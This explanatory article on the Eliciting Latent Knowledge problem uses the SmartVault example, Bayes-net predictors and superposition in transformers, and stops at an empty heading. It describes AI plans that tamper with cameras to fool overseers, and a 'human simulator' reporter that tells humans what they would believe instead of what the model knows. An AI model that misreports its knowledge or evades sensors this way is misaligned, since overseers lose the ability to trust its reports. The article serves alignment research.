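# Bayes-Net Models of a Predictor and Distributed Representations in Transformers

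## What is the Bayes-net picture of a predictor?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to say what it knows, including things that no human observer can check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on aligning powerful AI systems with human intentions, set out the problem in December 2021. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied it by imagining an AI that understands the world through a Bayes net, a graph of separate variables with a table of probabilities for each.

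Most large AI models in use today are transformers, which are neural networks with no such graph written into them. A transformer stores information in overlapping patterns of activity, with no unit set aside for each fact. Christiano and colleagues knew that real models are messier than a Bayes net. They used the net as a test case because it describes how an AI and a human might think simply enough to check a training method on paper. Whether their conclusions apply to transformers depends on which steps of the argument need separate variables.

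### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

The SmartVault is an imagined building that guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI operates them. The core of the AI is a predictor, a model trained to forecast what the camera will show next, given what it has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate the forecast videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The AI searches over many action sequences and carries out the one with the best-rated forecast.

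People rate the video even though they care about what happens in the room. A long sequence of actions that no human can follow might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and the forecast would still look perfect. More cameras would make this harder, but Christiano and colleagues doubted that extra sensors would be enough against very sophisticated plans. They also did not want safety to depend on an arms race between the owner's sensors and AI.

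If the predictor correctly forecasts that the screen will show a diamond after a theft, then some part of its computation must represent that the picture no longer matches the room. The proposed solution is therefore to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault for a while, so humans can follow everything that happens and easily spot any tampering. The humans answer questions about these episodes, and training adjusts the reporter until it gives the same answers. The hope is that the reporter will keep answering truthfully once the AI's plans become too clever for anyone to follow.

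### Bayes nets and inference

Judging that hope takes some account of what goes on inside the predictor, and this is where the Bayes net comes in. A Bayes net is a directed graph without loops. Each node is a variable (textbook treatments such as *Exploiting Causal Independence in Bayesian Network Inference* use the two words interchangeably), and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. The nodes with arrows into a given node are its parents. Every node has a table with the probability of each of its values for each combination of its parents' values. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete state of the world:

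P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The graph greatly reduces the number of probabilities that must be stored. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 joint states, but if no variable has more than three parents, the tables need at most 80 numbers. This saving depends on independence assumptions. Given the values of a node's parents, the other nodes upstream of it are assumed to carry no further information about it.

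Inference means working out the probabilities of unobserved nodes from the values of observed ones. The crude method is to list every complete state, strike out those that contradict the evidence, rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and add up those of the states in which the statement of interest is true. *High-Dimensional Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2021) gives the general form of that last step, a sum over all the remaining variables. The list doubles in length with every yes-or-no node, so a large net needs approximations. It is easy to run a net forwards, from causes to effects, by sampling each node in turn from the top, but reasoning back from an observation to its best explanation can be very hard. For the purposes of the argument, though, Christiano and colleagues suggest picturing the full list.

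Their predictor fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and the actions, infers a joint distribution over all the other nodes, and reads off the distribution for the second part of the video. The other nodes can represent anything, from whether the diamond is in the room to the voltage on a particular wire. The humans in the test case have their own Bayes net. They watch both parts of the video, see the actions, infer the rest, and answer questions using the relevant nodes.

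### An example with three variables

A net with three yes-or-no variables is enough to show how a reporter can go wrong. Let G mean that the diamond is gone, T that someone has tampered with the camera, and S that the video shows a diamond. G and T are independent given the actions, and S depends on both. S is false only when G is true and T is false, because a working camera shows whether the diamond is there and a tampered one always shows a diamond.

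Suppose the vault is considering a sequence of actions with some harmless-looking feature, say a burst of repeated reads from one location in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt the camera feed and sets P(T) at 0.4. The human sees the same reads, attaches no meaning to them, and sets P(T) at 0.01. Both put P(G) at 0.5. Each then has four possible worlds to consider:

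| World | Video shows diamond? | Predictor's probability | Human's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, camera sound | Yes | 0.30 | 0.495 |
| Diamond present, camera tampered with | Yes | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| Diamond gone, camera tampered with | Yes | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| Diamond gone, camera sound | No | 0.30 | 0.495 |

The search favours futures in which the video shows a diamond, so what matters is how likely the diamond is to be gone given S. Removing the last row leaves the predictor with a total probability of 0.7, of which 0.2 is the case where the diamond is gone, so P(G given S) = 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. The human's remaining total is 0.505, of which 0.005 is the case where the diamond is gone, so the human's answer is about 1%. The two nets have the same variables and arrows and differ in only one number, which changes the answer by a factor of nearly thirty.

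Christiano and colleagues give a similar case in an appendix, with a wider gap between the predictor and the human. The vault has only a 1% chance of stopping the robber. The predictor assigns tampering a probability of 49%, and the human assigns it 1%. Given a video that shows a diamond, the same arithmetic puts the probability that the diamond is gone at about 98% for the predictor and about 50% for the human.

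### Two reporters that training cannot tell apart

ARC wants a reporter it calls the direct translator, which converts the predictor's own conclusions into human concepts. In the three-variable example, the conversion is trivial because both nets have a node for G. The direct translator reports a 29% chance that the diamond is gone.

In general, the conversion takes more work. Christiano and colleagues imagine a human whose net has one node for the diamond's location, with values including "inside the SmartVault" and "out of the country", and a predictor whose net has a separate node for what occupies each point in space. The direct translator would loop over the points, find the diamond, and set the human's node to match. For stranger nets, they say they have no precise way to specify the conversion and no proof that one exists. Their working idea is that both nets predict well because both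 somehow correspond to reality, so a translation could go from the predictor's net to reality and then to the human's net.

ARC fears a reporter called the human simulator. It takes only the actions and the two parts of the video from the predictor's net, feeds them into a copy of the human's net, and does the human's inference. In the example it answers 1%, which accurately reflects what a human would believe after watching the video but leaves out the one thing the predictor had inferred that the human missed.

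In most of the easy training episodes, nobody has touched the camera, and both nets put T close to zero. If the video shows the diamond, both reporters answer that it is there. If the video shows an empty pedestal, only the last row of the table fits, and both answer that the diamond is gone. In other episodes, someone visibly tampers with the camera, for example by hanging a photograph in front of the lens, and both nets put T close to 1. Both reporters then say that the camera has been tampered with, but stay at 50% on whether the diamond is there unless there is some further clue, such as footage of the thief leaving with it. Any clue a human can read changes both nets' estimates in the same way. The two reporters agree on every label a human can give with confidence, so they get the same loss, the score that training tries to reduce, and something other than the data has to decide between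 them.

Mistakes in the labels make things worse because enough of them will push training towards the human simulator. Suppose the training set includes an episode with the suspicious memory reads in which the diamond is gone, but the human sees it on the video and labels it "present". Under the usual penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label, the penalty is 0.34 for the direct translator and 0.01 for the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside. They thought there were several promising ways to reduce the error rate, and that the two reporters would still tie even with perfect labels.

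Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved a version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They model the training environment as a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and its reward. Suppose the evaluator who grades the answers never errs in training but would err in some situation outside it, and suppose the training method does not favor any agent over others that do equally well on the training cases. Then the method may produce an agent that gives the evaluator's best guess instead of its own. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and the mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent will give the evaluator's best guess instead of its own.

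The proof and the three-variable example both assume that the agent and its developers share one set of variables. In both, the human simulator is a threat even without an ontology mismatch, which is a difference between the basic concepts the predictor uses and those humans use. A mismatch makes the direct translator harder to specify and increases the computation needed to run it. ARC's later counterexamples rely heavily on this difficulty. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

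### The builder-breaker game

The argument so far is one round of a game that Christiano and colleagues use as their research method. A builder proposes ways of training a reporter and a breaker tries to defeat them. In practice one researcher can play both parts. A round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy. Here it is to train on questions that humans can answer confidently.
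2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail. Here the predictor and the human each do inference in a Bayes net, and the nets differ.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that test case, which is the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead, which is the human simulator.
5. The builder can attack the scenario, by demanding more detail, by finding an inconsistency in it, or by arguing that training would find the good reporter after all.

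If the attack succeeds, the breaker must find a new test case. If it fails, the builder can usually revise the description of the desired reporter before having to find a new strategy. The breaker's test case has to be coherent but need not be likely, because the aim is a strategy that works however the predictor makes its predictions. ARC defends the simplicity of the Bayes net with the same argument. The game ends when a strategy survives every attack anyone can think of and is ready for experiments, or when one test case defeats every strategy and casts doubt on whether the problem can be solved.

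The breaker can use the same kind of counterexample against many proposals. If the builder proposes to minimise some loss, the breaker imagines a model that picks each answer solely to minimise that loss. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* tells contest entrants to expect such counterexamples, in which "you get what you train for". The human simulator is a counterexample of this kind to the easy-questions strategy, because training rewards agreement with human labels and the reporter computes the labels humans would give.

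To win the round, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. A bad answer alone is not enough, because a model can answer badly out of ignorance or because the question was vague. The model understands the question well enough if it can predict what humans would say about almost any hypothetical case involving the same words. For the answer to be unambiguously wrong, it usually has to concern something concrete, and the situation has to be a central example of its kind. Stealing the diamond and leaving a fake qualifies, but replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years does not. The human has to understand what it means for the diamond to be gone, but doesn't need to follow how the theft happened. The best evidence that the model knows its answer is wrong is that it correctly predicts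 the observable consequences of an event while answering that the event did not happen.

By these rules, the numbers in the three-variable example make a weak counterexample. The predictor assigns a 71% probability to the diamond still being there. Friedl and colleagues count an answer as honest if it names the value the agent considers most probable, so both reporters would honestly answer "present". They differ only if they have to state probabilities or if the question is about the camera. Given S, the predictor puts tampering at 0.4/0.7, or 57%, and the human puts it at 2%, so the direct translator says the camera has been tampered with and the human simulator says it has not. A breaker could strengthen the counterexample by raising the predictor's P(G) and P(T) to 0.99 and leaving the human's net unchanged. The predictor would then assign a 99% probability to the diamond being gone,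 while the human simulator would still report 1%.

### What a transformer has instead of nodes

All of this assumes that the predictor has a specific place where G is stored, but a transformer isn't built with one. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are small chunks such as pieces of words or, in a vault, pieces of video frames and encoded actions. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. The numbers the model computes on a particular input are its activations. Its weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same from one input to the next.

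Each layer has two parts, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe in their standard form. An attention module moves information between token positions. At each position it computes how much weight to give the others, then brings in a weighted mix of what they hold. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger space, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number there, and compresses the result back to the original size. Neither part overwrites what it was given. Each adds its output to the running total, so that if h is the vector at some position when it enters a layer,

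h′ = h + attention output

h″ = h′ + MLP output

and h″ goes on to the next layer. This running vector is the residual stream. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare it to a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token, and those scores are the model's forecast.

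Nothing in the residual stream separates one variable from another. It has numbered coordinates, but Barez and colleagues point out that no operation there singles them out. One could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to compensate, and get a model that computes the same thing with different numbers in the vector. So there is no special reason to expect the 38th number to mean anything by itself. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) qualifies this slightly, reporting that the stream has no preferred directions before training but that training makes certain coordinates stand out statistically. This is much weaker than having a coordinate that means "the diamond is gone".

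The units inside an MLP are better candidates, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately and so gives each axis its own role. But many of these units respond to several unrelated things, possibly because the model represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) usefully distinguishes neurons and attention heads, which are parts of the architecture, from features, which are properties of the input that a network represents. It treats features as hypotheses about which variables the model uses. The definition of a Bayes net includes its list of variables, so no such hypotheses are needed.

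Researchers usually test such a hypothesis with a probe, a small model trained to read a property from activations. To look for G, a researcher would run the transformer on thousands of episodes in which someone had checked the pedestal, record the residual stream h at some layer, and fit a vector of weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high when the diamond is gone and low when it is there. This probe is a very simple reporter, and it has the same problem as other reporters. If the labels come only from episodes that humans could judge correctly, a direction that represents "the diamond is gone" fits them as well as one that represents "a human would think the diamond is gone".

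## Does a test case have to be realistic?

One objection to ARC's argument is that a transformer has no nodes built into it. If no trained network is a Bayes net, then a failure in an imagined world where the predictor is one may have no bearing on the networks people build. Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't really expect either the AI or the human to use a Bayes net. They expect any real predictor to be messy. It might rely on simple heuristics, use different kinds of model in different situations, reason deductively, learn while it runs, or use algorithms nobody has thought of. But they argue that a strategy meant for the worst case has to handle a Bayes-net predictor anyway, and that a messier one is unlikely to be easier.

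### ARC's reply

ARC wants a strategy that works on every predictor, mostly because a method that works on AI of roughly human ability might fail soon after AI passes that level, leaving little time to find another. Tests on weaker models might not clearly reveal the problem in advance. The approach is also practical, because researchers can check many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one.

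ARC doesn't count every conceivable failure, however. For example, a reporter could answer correctly in every year except 2022, when it always says "banana". Christiano and colleagues exclude such reporters because they think realistic regularization (pressure during training towards simpler models) would prevent them. So the game already includes some judgement about which reporters training is likely to produce. But they want a strategy that works whatever internal form the predictor takes under gradient descent, the standard training method, which changes a network's weights in small steps to reduce the loss.

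The reply also works only if a predictor could use Bayes-net inference. Christiano and colleagues say that their test case is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible. This is right for small nets, but for large ones it holds only if the inference is approximate. Even three hundred yes-or-no nodes have more joint states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and one of ARC's later counterexamples involves a net with 10¹³ nodes. The basic counterexample still works with approximate inference, because it only requires the predictor to reach a better conclusion about the diamond than the human does.

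They also suggest that real predictors probably do something similar to Bayes-net inference some of the time, alongside other things, in which case any solution would have to handle the difficulties of the Bayes net among others. They offer this as a judgement, without experiments, and the worst-case argument doesn't depend on it.

The weakest part of the reply is the claim that messiness is unlikely to make honesty easier. Christiano and colleagues find it odd that a reporter could work on realistic predictors but fail on a simple one for which they can describe what an honest reporter would do. But a strategy might work on real networks because it relies on something they have in common. Suppose every trained transformer represented "the diamond is gone" along a single direction in its activations, and the training labels were good enough to identify that direction. A reporter that could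 only read single directions would be honest on transformers. It could still fail on a Bayes-net predictor in which the diamond's location was a complicated function of thousands of nodes. That would not be odd, although the strategy would no longer aim to work in the worst case.

They do allow that messiness could change when the problems appear. They give a caricature in which a method works as long as the predictor's Bayes net has fewer than 10⁹ parameters. On a realistic AI, the method might keep working up to 10¹² parameters, because most of those would not belong to a single model of the world. The numbers are only illustrative, but a delay of that size would matter a great deal to a developer who wants to know whether a method will work on the next model, while for ARC it would only postpone the failure, because ARC wants methods that work at every scale.

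### Other test cases

An earlier version of ARC's report covered a much broader range of test cases than the Bayes net, including predictors that reason in propositional logic. Such a predictor might store the sentences "if a program keeps reading this memory location, the camera feed is corrupted" and "a program keeps reading this memory location", and derive "the camera feed is corrupted". The direct translator would have to learn what the predictor's sentences mean and restate them in human terms. The human simulator would predict what a person would conclude from the video, without using those sentences.

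Christiano and colleagues report that similar counterexamples applied to every simple case they tried. They think logical deductions behave much like the updates in an approximate inference algorithm, and they count deduction from premises in first-order logic as "inference" when they define the problem of matching two world models. They say their arguments carry over immediately to richer probabilistic models. They find this less obvious for models that aren't Bayesian, but expect the basic idea to apply very widely.

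A counterexample that still works when the predictor stores logical sentences instead of Bayes-net nodes may not work for transformers. A stored sentence is a separate item with its own meaning, just as a node is, so the counterexample may still depend on the predictor having separate items of some kind.

ARC worked out one other case in unusual detail, set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between alive and dead according to fixed rules. The predictor keeps a probability distribution over whole histories of the grid. The humans see only the total number of live cells in large blocks, and think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or move. To find the probability that an object is at a given place, the direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes up the object and adds the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern appears there. Nobody expects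 a real predictor to face a world like this, but the case is useful because the right answer is exactly defined, so nobody can blame a failure on vagueness about what honesty would mean.

### Training strategies without nodes

The objection would be much stronger if ARC's proposed solutions needed a Bayes net, but ARC's formal statement of the problem doesn't mention one. The problem starts with any architecture, a loss and an algorithm for reducing the loss. A solution has to supply a modified architecture that can also answer questions, and a way to train it with a similar amount of computation. The new model must run about as fast as the original and do about as well at the original task. It must not give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another.

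To make the training strategies concrete, Christiano and colleagues write them out for a variational autoencoder. This is a model that learns to summarize each observation as a list of numbers, called the latent state or z, and to reconstruct the observation from the list. In their version, z is a vector of floats, which are ordinary decimal numbers as a computer stores them. The model has three parts:

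- The prediction part sees the first part of the video and the actions, and gives a probability distribution over z.
- The posterior part also sees the second part of the video, and gives a revised distribution over z.
- The observation part sees only z, and gives a distribution over the second part of the video.

The standard loss for one episode, with z drawn from the posterior distribution, is

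loss = KL(posterior ‖ prediction) − log P(second part of video | z)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. This term is large when the model's distribution over z after the episode is far from the one it predicted beforehand. The other term is large when z predicts poorly what the camera showed. The pseudocode in the report draws z from the prediction part rather than the posterior part. That looks like a mistake, because the posterior part could then copy the prediction part and ignore the rest of the video.

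The reporter receives a question and a z drawn from the posterior distribution. Humans who know the actions and have watched both parts of the video penalize bad answers, and training adjusts the reporter to reduce the penalty. The procedure is the same whether z represents "the diamond is gone" in one number, in a pattern across many numbers, or only as a complicated function of all of them. A human simulator is possible in every case if z retains enough about the actions and the first part of the video. The simulator can turn z back into a video and work out what a human would think after watching it. Christiano and colleagues believe that essentially the same counterexamples apply to this model, although some of their proposals look more plausible in this form.

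One could still draw a Bayes net for z, but it would make no independence assumptions. The model generates the numbers in z one at a time, and each can depend on all the earlier ones, so the graph would have an arrow from every number to every later one. The numbers also need not correspond to anything a person could name.

The main text describes several strategies in terms of nodes, such as a translator that checks for a diamond by testing whether two particular nodes are equal. But in the pseudocode, the reporter works on z, or on the random numbers used to generate z. Nodes are therefore part of the test case, not the training method. A strategy that doesn't mention nodes can still depend on how the predictor arranges its information. For example, if training penalizes the reporter for slow answers, the direct translator does worse when "the diamond is gone" takes a long time to decode.

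### Is the Bayes net the worst case?

When the report came out, readers also questioned the test case's model of the people who label the data. ARC assumes that these people, too, think in a Bayes net, and one reader saw no argument that this was a sensible model of human reasoning. ARC again argued from the worst case, replying that beings who reason this way are possible and that alignment should not fail in a world that contains them.

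The reader then asked whether this meant the Bayes net was not the worst case. A solution for the worst case covers every case, but a solution for one simple case might fail on others. ARC answered that the Bayes net was only the breaker's choice for one round of the builder-breaker game. If the builder finds a strategy that handles it, the breaker can respond with a human or a predictor that works differently. ARC thought it very plausible that such a counterexample would turn up. The builder can also use human abilities that a fixed Bayes net lacks, such as learning new things by experiment.

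The Bayes net is an easy case, and ARC uses it because strategies already fail there. ARC also guessed that if matching an AI's concepts to a human's is impossible, it is most likely impossible even for humans who think in Bayes nets. If that guess is right, the simple case contains the main obstacle.

Another reader doubted that gradient descent could learn a Bayes net. Gradient descent makes small changes to numbers, whereas an arrow in a graph is either there or not, and the number of possible graphs is enormous. ARC replied that the test case involves training an ordinary neural network, not a Bayes net, and that the network's internal computation happens to carry out or approximate inference in a Bayes net. ARC didn't think this was particularly realistic either, but expected a method that failed here to fail in messier cases too.

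This answers the reader's objection, since a network can gradually strengthen or weaken a dependence without switching an arrow on or off. A better objection remains, that gradient descent on a particular architecture might never arrive at such a computation.

### Where realism matters

Whether a test case has to be realistic depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. The conclusion might be that a strategy is not guaranteed to work in every case, that the strategy will fail in practice, or that a repair that works for Bayes nets will also work for transformers.

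A universal guarantee is the claim that the strategy yields an honest reporter for every predictor training could produce. A single exception, however rare, makes the claim false. But the exception must be a predictor that training could produce, so logical and physical possibility are not quite enough. A proof that the architecture or the training method cannot produce such a predictor would therefore defeat the counterexample.

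Christiano and colleagues accept arguments of this form. One of their strategies uses AI assistants to teach humans what the predictor knows. The breaker objects that gradient descent may find knowledge that humans and their assistants could not reach by ordinary science with a similar amount of computation. According to a footnote, the builder could undermine this objection by showing that groups of humans doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. Without such an argument, the breaker can answer "no" whenever the builder asks whether some experiment would reveal the missing fact. Christiano and colleagues say in another footnote that the builder may point to an important property of human learning that the Bayes net leaves out, and demand a test case that includes it.

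A builder could make the same demand about transformers. If a strategy relies on the way transformers store information, the breaker has to describe a predictor that stores information in that way and still ends up with a bad reporter. The builder has to do more than point out that transformers have no nodes, because a network can compute the same thing as a Bayes net without having one built in. To prove that a transformer can't do this, the builder would have to rule out approximate inference and every way of encoding the variables in the activations. The proof would also have to cover very small Bayes nets, such as the three-variable diamond example, which takes only a few multiplications and additions and one division.

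Predicting failure in practice is different, because then the odds matter. The chance that a strategy fails is at least

P(the predictor resembles the test case) × P(training finds a bad reporter, given such a predictor)

If the first probability were 10% and the second 50%, the test case would account for a 5% chance of failure. The counterexample doesn't supply either number, and even within the test case the two reporters only tie.

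Christiano and colleagues think a strategy can be useful even if they have found a counterexample to it. If they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different data and different penalties, including several penalties with known counterexamples. They would treat an action as problematic if any reporter's output indicated sensor tampering. They thought this could plausibly work in practice for straightforward cases, including mismatches between the predictor's concepts and the human's. They thought it would almost certainly break down for models large enough to carry out their own optimization internally.

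Realism matters most for whether a repair that works in Bayes nets would also work in transformers. Christiano and colleagues didn't promise that it would. They called a solution for the simple cases a useful first step and expected that moving to messier systems would eventually take experiments. They were also very unsure how much of the problem the simple cases contain, and said matching the two sets of concepts might be 50% of the remaining difficulty or 5%.

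*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* includes a harder case that shows how a repair could fail. Once a predictor has worked out what objects are in a room, it might train a small model of its own to simulate them faster. Each new input could then produce a new inner model with its own concepts, which a reporter that had learned one fixed translation could not read. The reporter would have to learn a new translation each time, and if it did this by imitating human answers, it would become a human simulator again. A repair that needed a list of the predictor's variables would have a problem even sooner, because someone would first have to find those variables in the transformer.

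## How do transformers store information without one unit per variable?

In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many items. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls the alternative, with one unit for each item, a local representation. A predictor's variables would be easy to find if they were stored locally, because anyone who knew which unit stood for "the diamond is gone" could read that variable's value off the unit.

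Suppose a network with a distributed code learns that chimpanzees like onions. It stores the fact by changing the connections from the units that are active in the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern shares many of those units, so the network also becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions. In a local code, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections would not affect the gorilla unit, so generalizing would require another mechanism. When overlapping patterns represent unrelated items, storing a fact about one disturbs what is stored about the other, which is called interference. Making the patterns perpendicular would prevent interference, but also the useful generalization.

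Hinton and colleagues thought of distributed representations as one way to implement structured schemes, such as semantic networks (graphs of linked concepts), in a network of simple units. They warned against treating distributed representations as an alternative to such schemes. The same reasoning applies to a Bayes net, which is also an abstract scheme.

### Superposition

Superposition is one type of distributed representation, according to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a search for features in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The standard account of it comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They treat an activation vector h as a sum of feature directions:

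h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

Each w is a fixed direction, here with length 1, and each x is the strength of that feature on the current input, or zero if the feature is absent. A later layer can read the first feature by taking the dot product of h with w₁:

w₁·h = x₁ + x₂(w₁·w₂) + … + xₙ(w₁·wₙ)

The first term is the right answer and the rest is interference. The interference disappears if all the directions are perpendicular, but a space can hold only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. If the directions can be slightly off perpendicular, the number that can fit grows exponentially with the dimension.

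This works only if features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any one input. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, show why with two yes-or-no features stored in one number, h = x₁ − x₂. A positive h means the first feature is present, a negative h means the second is, and zero means neither. The code fails only when both are present. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are present in 1 in 10,000 inputs. Storing one feature and ignoring the other would be wrong about the ignored one in 1% of inputs.

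The read-out here has to be nonlinear. It applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to both h and −h. A linear read-out can never account for more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the two are, so a low score from a linear probe is weak evidence that a feature is missing.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. These experiments showed that training can produce superposition, but Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over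 to real networks.

### The diamond example in two dimensions

The three variables from the vault, G (diamond gone), T (camera tampered with) and S (video shows a diamond), illustrate how superposition can affect a reporter. Suppose the network represents them with unit vectors g, t and s, which lie in a plane 120 degrees apart, and adds up the vectors for whichever statements are true. Any two of the vectors have a dot product of −½, and all three sum to zero.

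| World | True statements | Stored vector | g·h | t·h | s·h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, camera sound | S | s | −½ | −½ | 1 |
| Diamond present, camera tampered with | T, S | t + s = −g | −1 | ½ | ½ |
| Diamond gone, camera tampered with | G, T, S | g + t + s = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diamond gone, camera sound | G | g | 1 | −½ | −½ |

A simple read-out would count a statement as true if its dot product is positive. This gives the right answers in three of the four worlds. In the other, the hidden theft, every dot product is zero, so the read-out counts no statement as true.

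The information is still there, because the four worlds have four different vectors. Even the dot products give all twelve entries correctly if the cut-off is changed so that anything above −¼ counts as true. But a probe might not learn this cut-off. Suppose it reads along g and its training labels cover only the three worlds without the hidden theft. In those worlds, the lowest value with the diamond gone is 1, and the highest with the diamond present is −½. A cut-off halfway between them, at ¼, would wrongly classify the diamond as present in the hidden theft.

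The code also requires that the three statements are never all false at once. A world where they were would have the zero vector too, and Shi and colleagues point out that, in this arrangement, no read-out could distinguish it from the other world with that vector. This can't happen in the vault, because a working camera shows the diamond whenever it is there.

A linear probe can read G and T separately but can't detect the combination "gone and tampered with". Zero lies halfway between g and −g, so the probe's score for the hidden theft is always the average of its scores for two harmless or obvious worlds, and can't be higher than both. Two ReLU units can detect the combination by computing ReLU(g·h) + ReLU(−g·h), which is 0 for the hidden theft and at least ½ in the other worlds.

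The vectors in this example record which world is actual. A predictor that is unsure would also have to store the probability of each world, and the example doesn't show how it might do that.

### Thousands of dimensions

Features interfere with each other much less in a space with thousands of dimensions than in one with two. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, the squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/4,096, so a typical overlap is 1/64, or about 0.016. If 50 features are active, each with strength 1, their overlaps with any other direction mostly cancel because they are as likely to be negative as positive. The typical total is √50/64, or about 0.11, so the read-out is close to 1 for a feature that is present and close to 0 for one that is absent. A cut-off of ½ would count an absent feature as present about three times in a million. A model could therefore store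 a million features this way and make about three such mistakes on each input.

The noise depends on how many features are active. The number of stored features matters only because each one adds another chance of a mistake. With 1,000 active features, the noise would be about 0.49, so a cut-off of ½ would be nearly useless.

These are averages. If all 50 overlaps had the same sign, they would add up to about 0.78, enough to make an absent feature look present. Shi and colleagues report that avoiding this error for every combination of active features with a single linear read-out requires a width that grows almost with the square of the number active. A method that searches for the smallest set of features that could explain h needs a width only roughly proportional to that number.

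Combinations of features that interfere with each other may be rare in ordinary data, but someone can search for them. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, small input changes designed to make the interference add up became more than three times as damaging once superposition had formed. The vault AI's search for a good-looking forecast might also find inputs on which the predictor's features interfere.

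### How far large models rely on superposition

The best direct evidence for superposition in large models concerns their last step. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) analysed four families of open language models and concluded that all exhibit strong superposition, in which a model represents all of its features and lets them overlap. The paper's theory predicts that the part of the loss due to interference is inversely proportional to the model's width. In the models, it fell with roughly the 0.91 power of width, close to the predicted power of 1.

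But Shi and colleagues note that this analysis treats each token as a feature and looks only at the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for every token. A language model usually has many more tokens than dimensions, so the tokens' directions have to overlap. The result gives little evidence about how the middle layers would store a fact such as "the diamond is gone".

Units that respond to several unrelated things are weaker evidence of superposition than they seem. If a network stores two features at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to its units, each unit responds to both features even though the features don't overlap. Training can also assign several features to one unit by accident, even when there is room to separate them. Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model. In late 2026, Barez and colleagues still described superposition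 in large language models as a hypothesis.

### Computing with overlapping features

A predictor must combine facts as well as store them. For example, it must conclude from "the memory reads are suspicious" and "the video looks normal" that the camera may be showing a false picture. The obvious way to compute whether two features are both present is to give each pair its own unit, which would take 499,500 units for 1,000 features.

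In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues proved that a network can detect pairs of features with far fewer than one unit per pair. In their construction, each unit receives input from a random subset of the features and becomes active when at least two of them are present. Averaging the activations of the units connected to both features in a pair shows whether that pair is present. Other features sometimes activate the same units, but averaging keeps the error small if few features are present at once. The number of units needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, even when the input features are themselves in superposition.

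The proof concerns very large networks and leaves out factors that can be enormous. Shi and colleagues calculate that one of these factors is about 25 billion for a million features in the version with separate inputs. The proof also doesn't establish whether training would find such weights. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden units on a task with 100 features, and it did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Shi and colleagues report that later work traced this advantage to an accidental mixing term in the task. Without that term, and with the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the others. It spread the features across shared units only when the loss weighted large errors more heavily, with each feature using 5 to 7 units and each unit serving 10 to 12 features.

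Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes every pair readable. A probe may therefore find "gone and tampered with" in a trained network even if the network never uses it, and only interventions on the activations can show whether the network does.

Interference also affects the weights. An arrow in a Bayes net represents a dependence, but in a network with superposition, a nonzero weight between two features can reflect a real dependence or just the overlap between their directions. Even someone who had found the variables would therefore have trouble reading the graph from the weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider interference a central obstacle to understanding a whole model, as opposed to explaining its behaviour on one example.

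### Curves and surfaces

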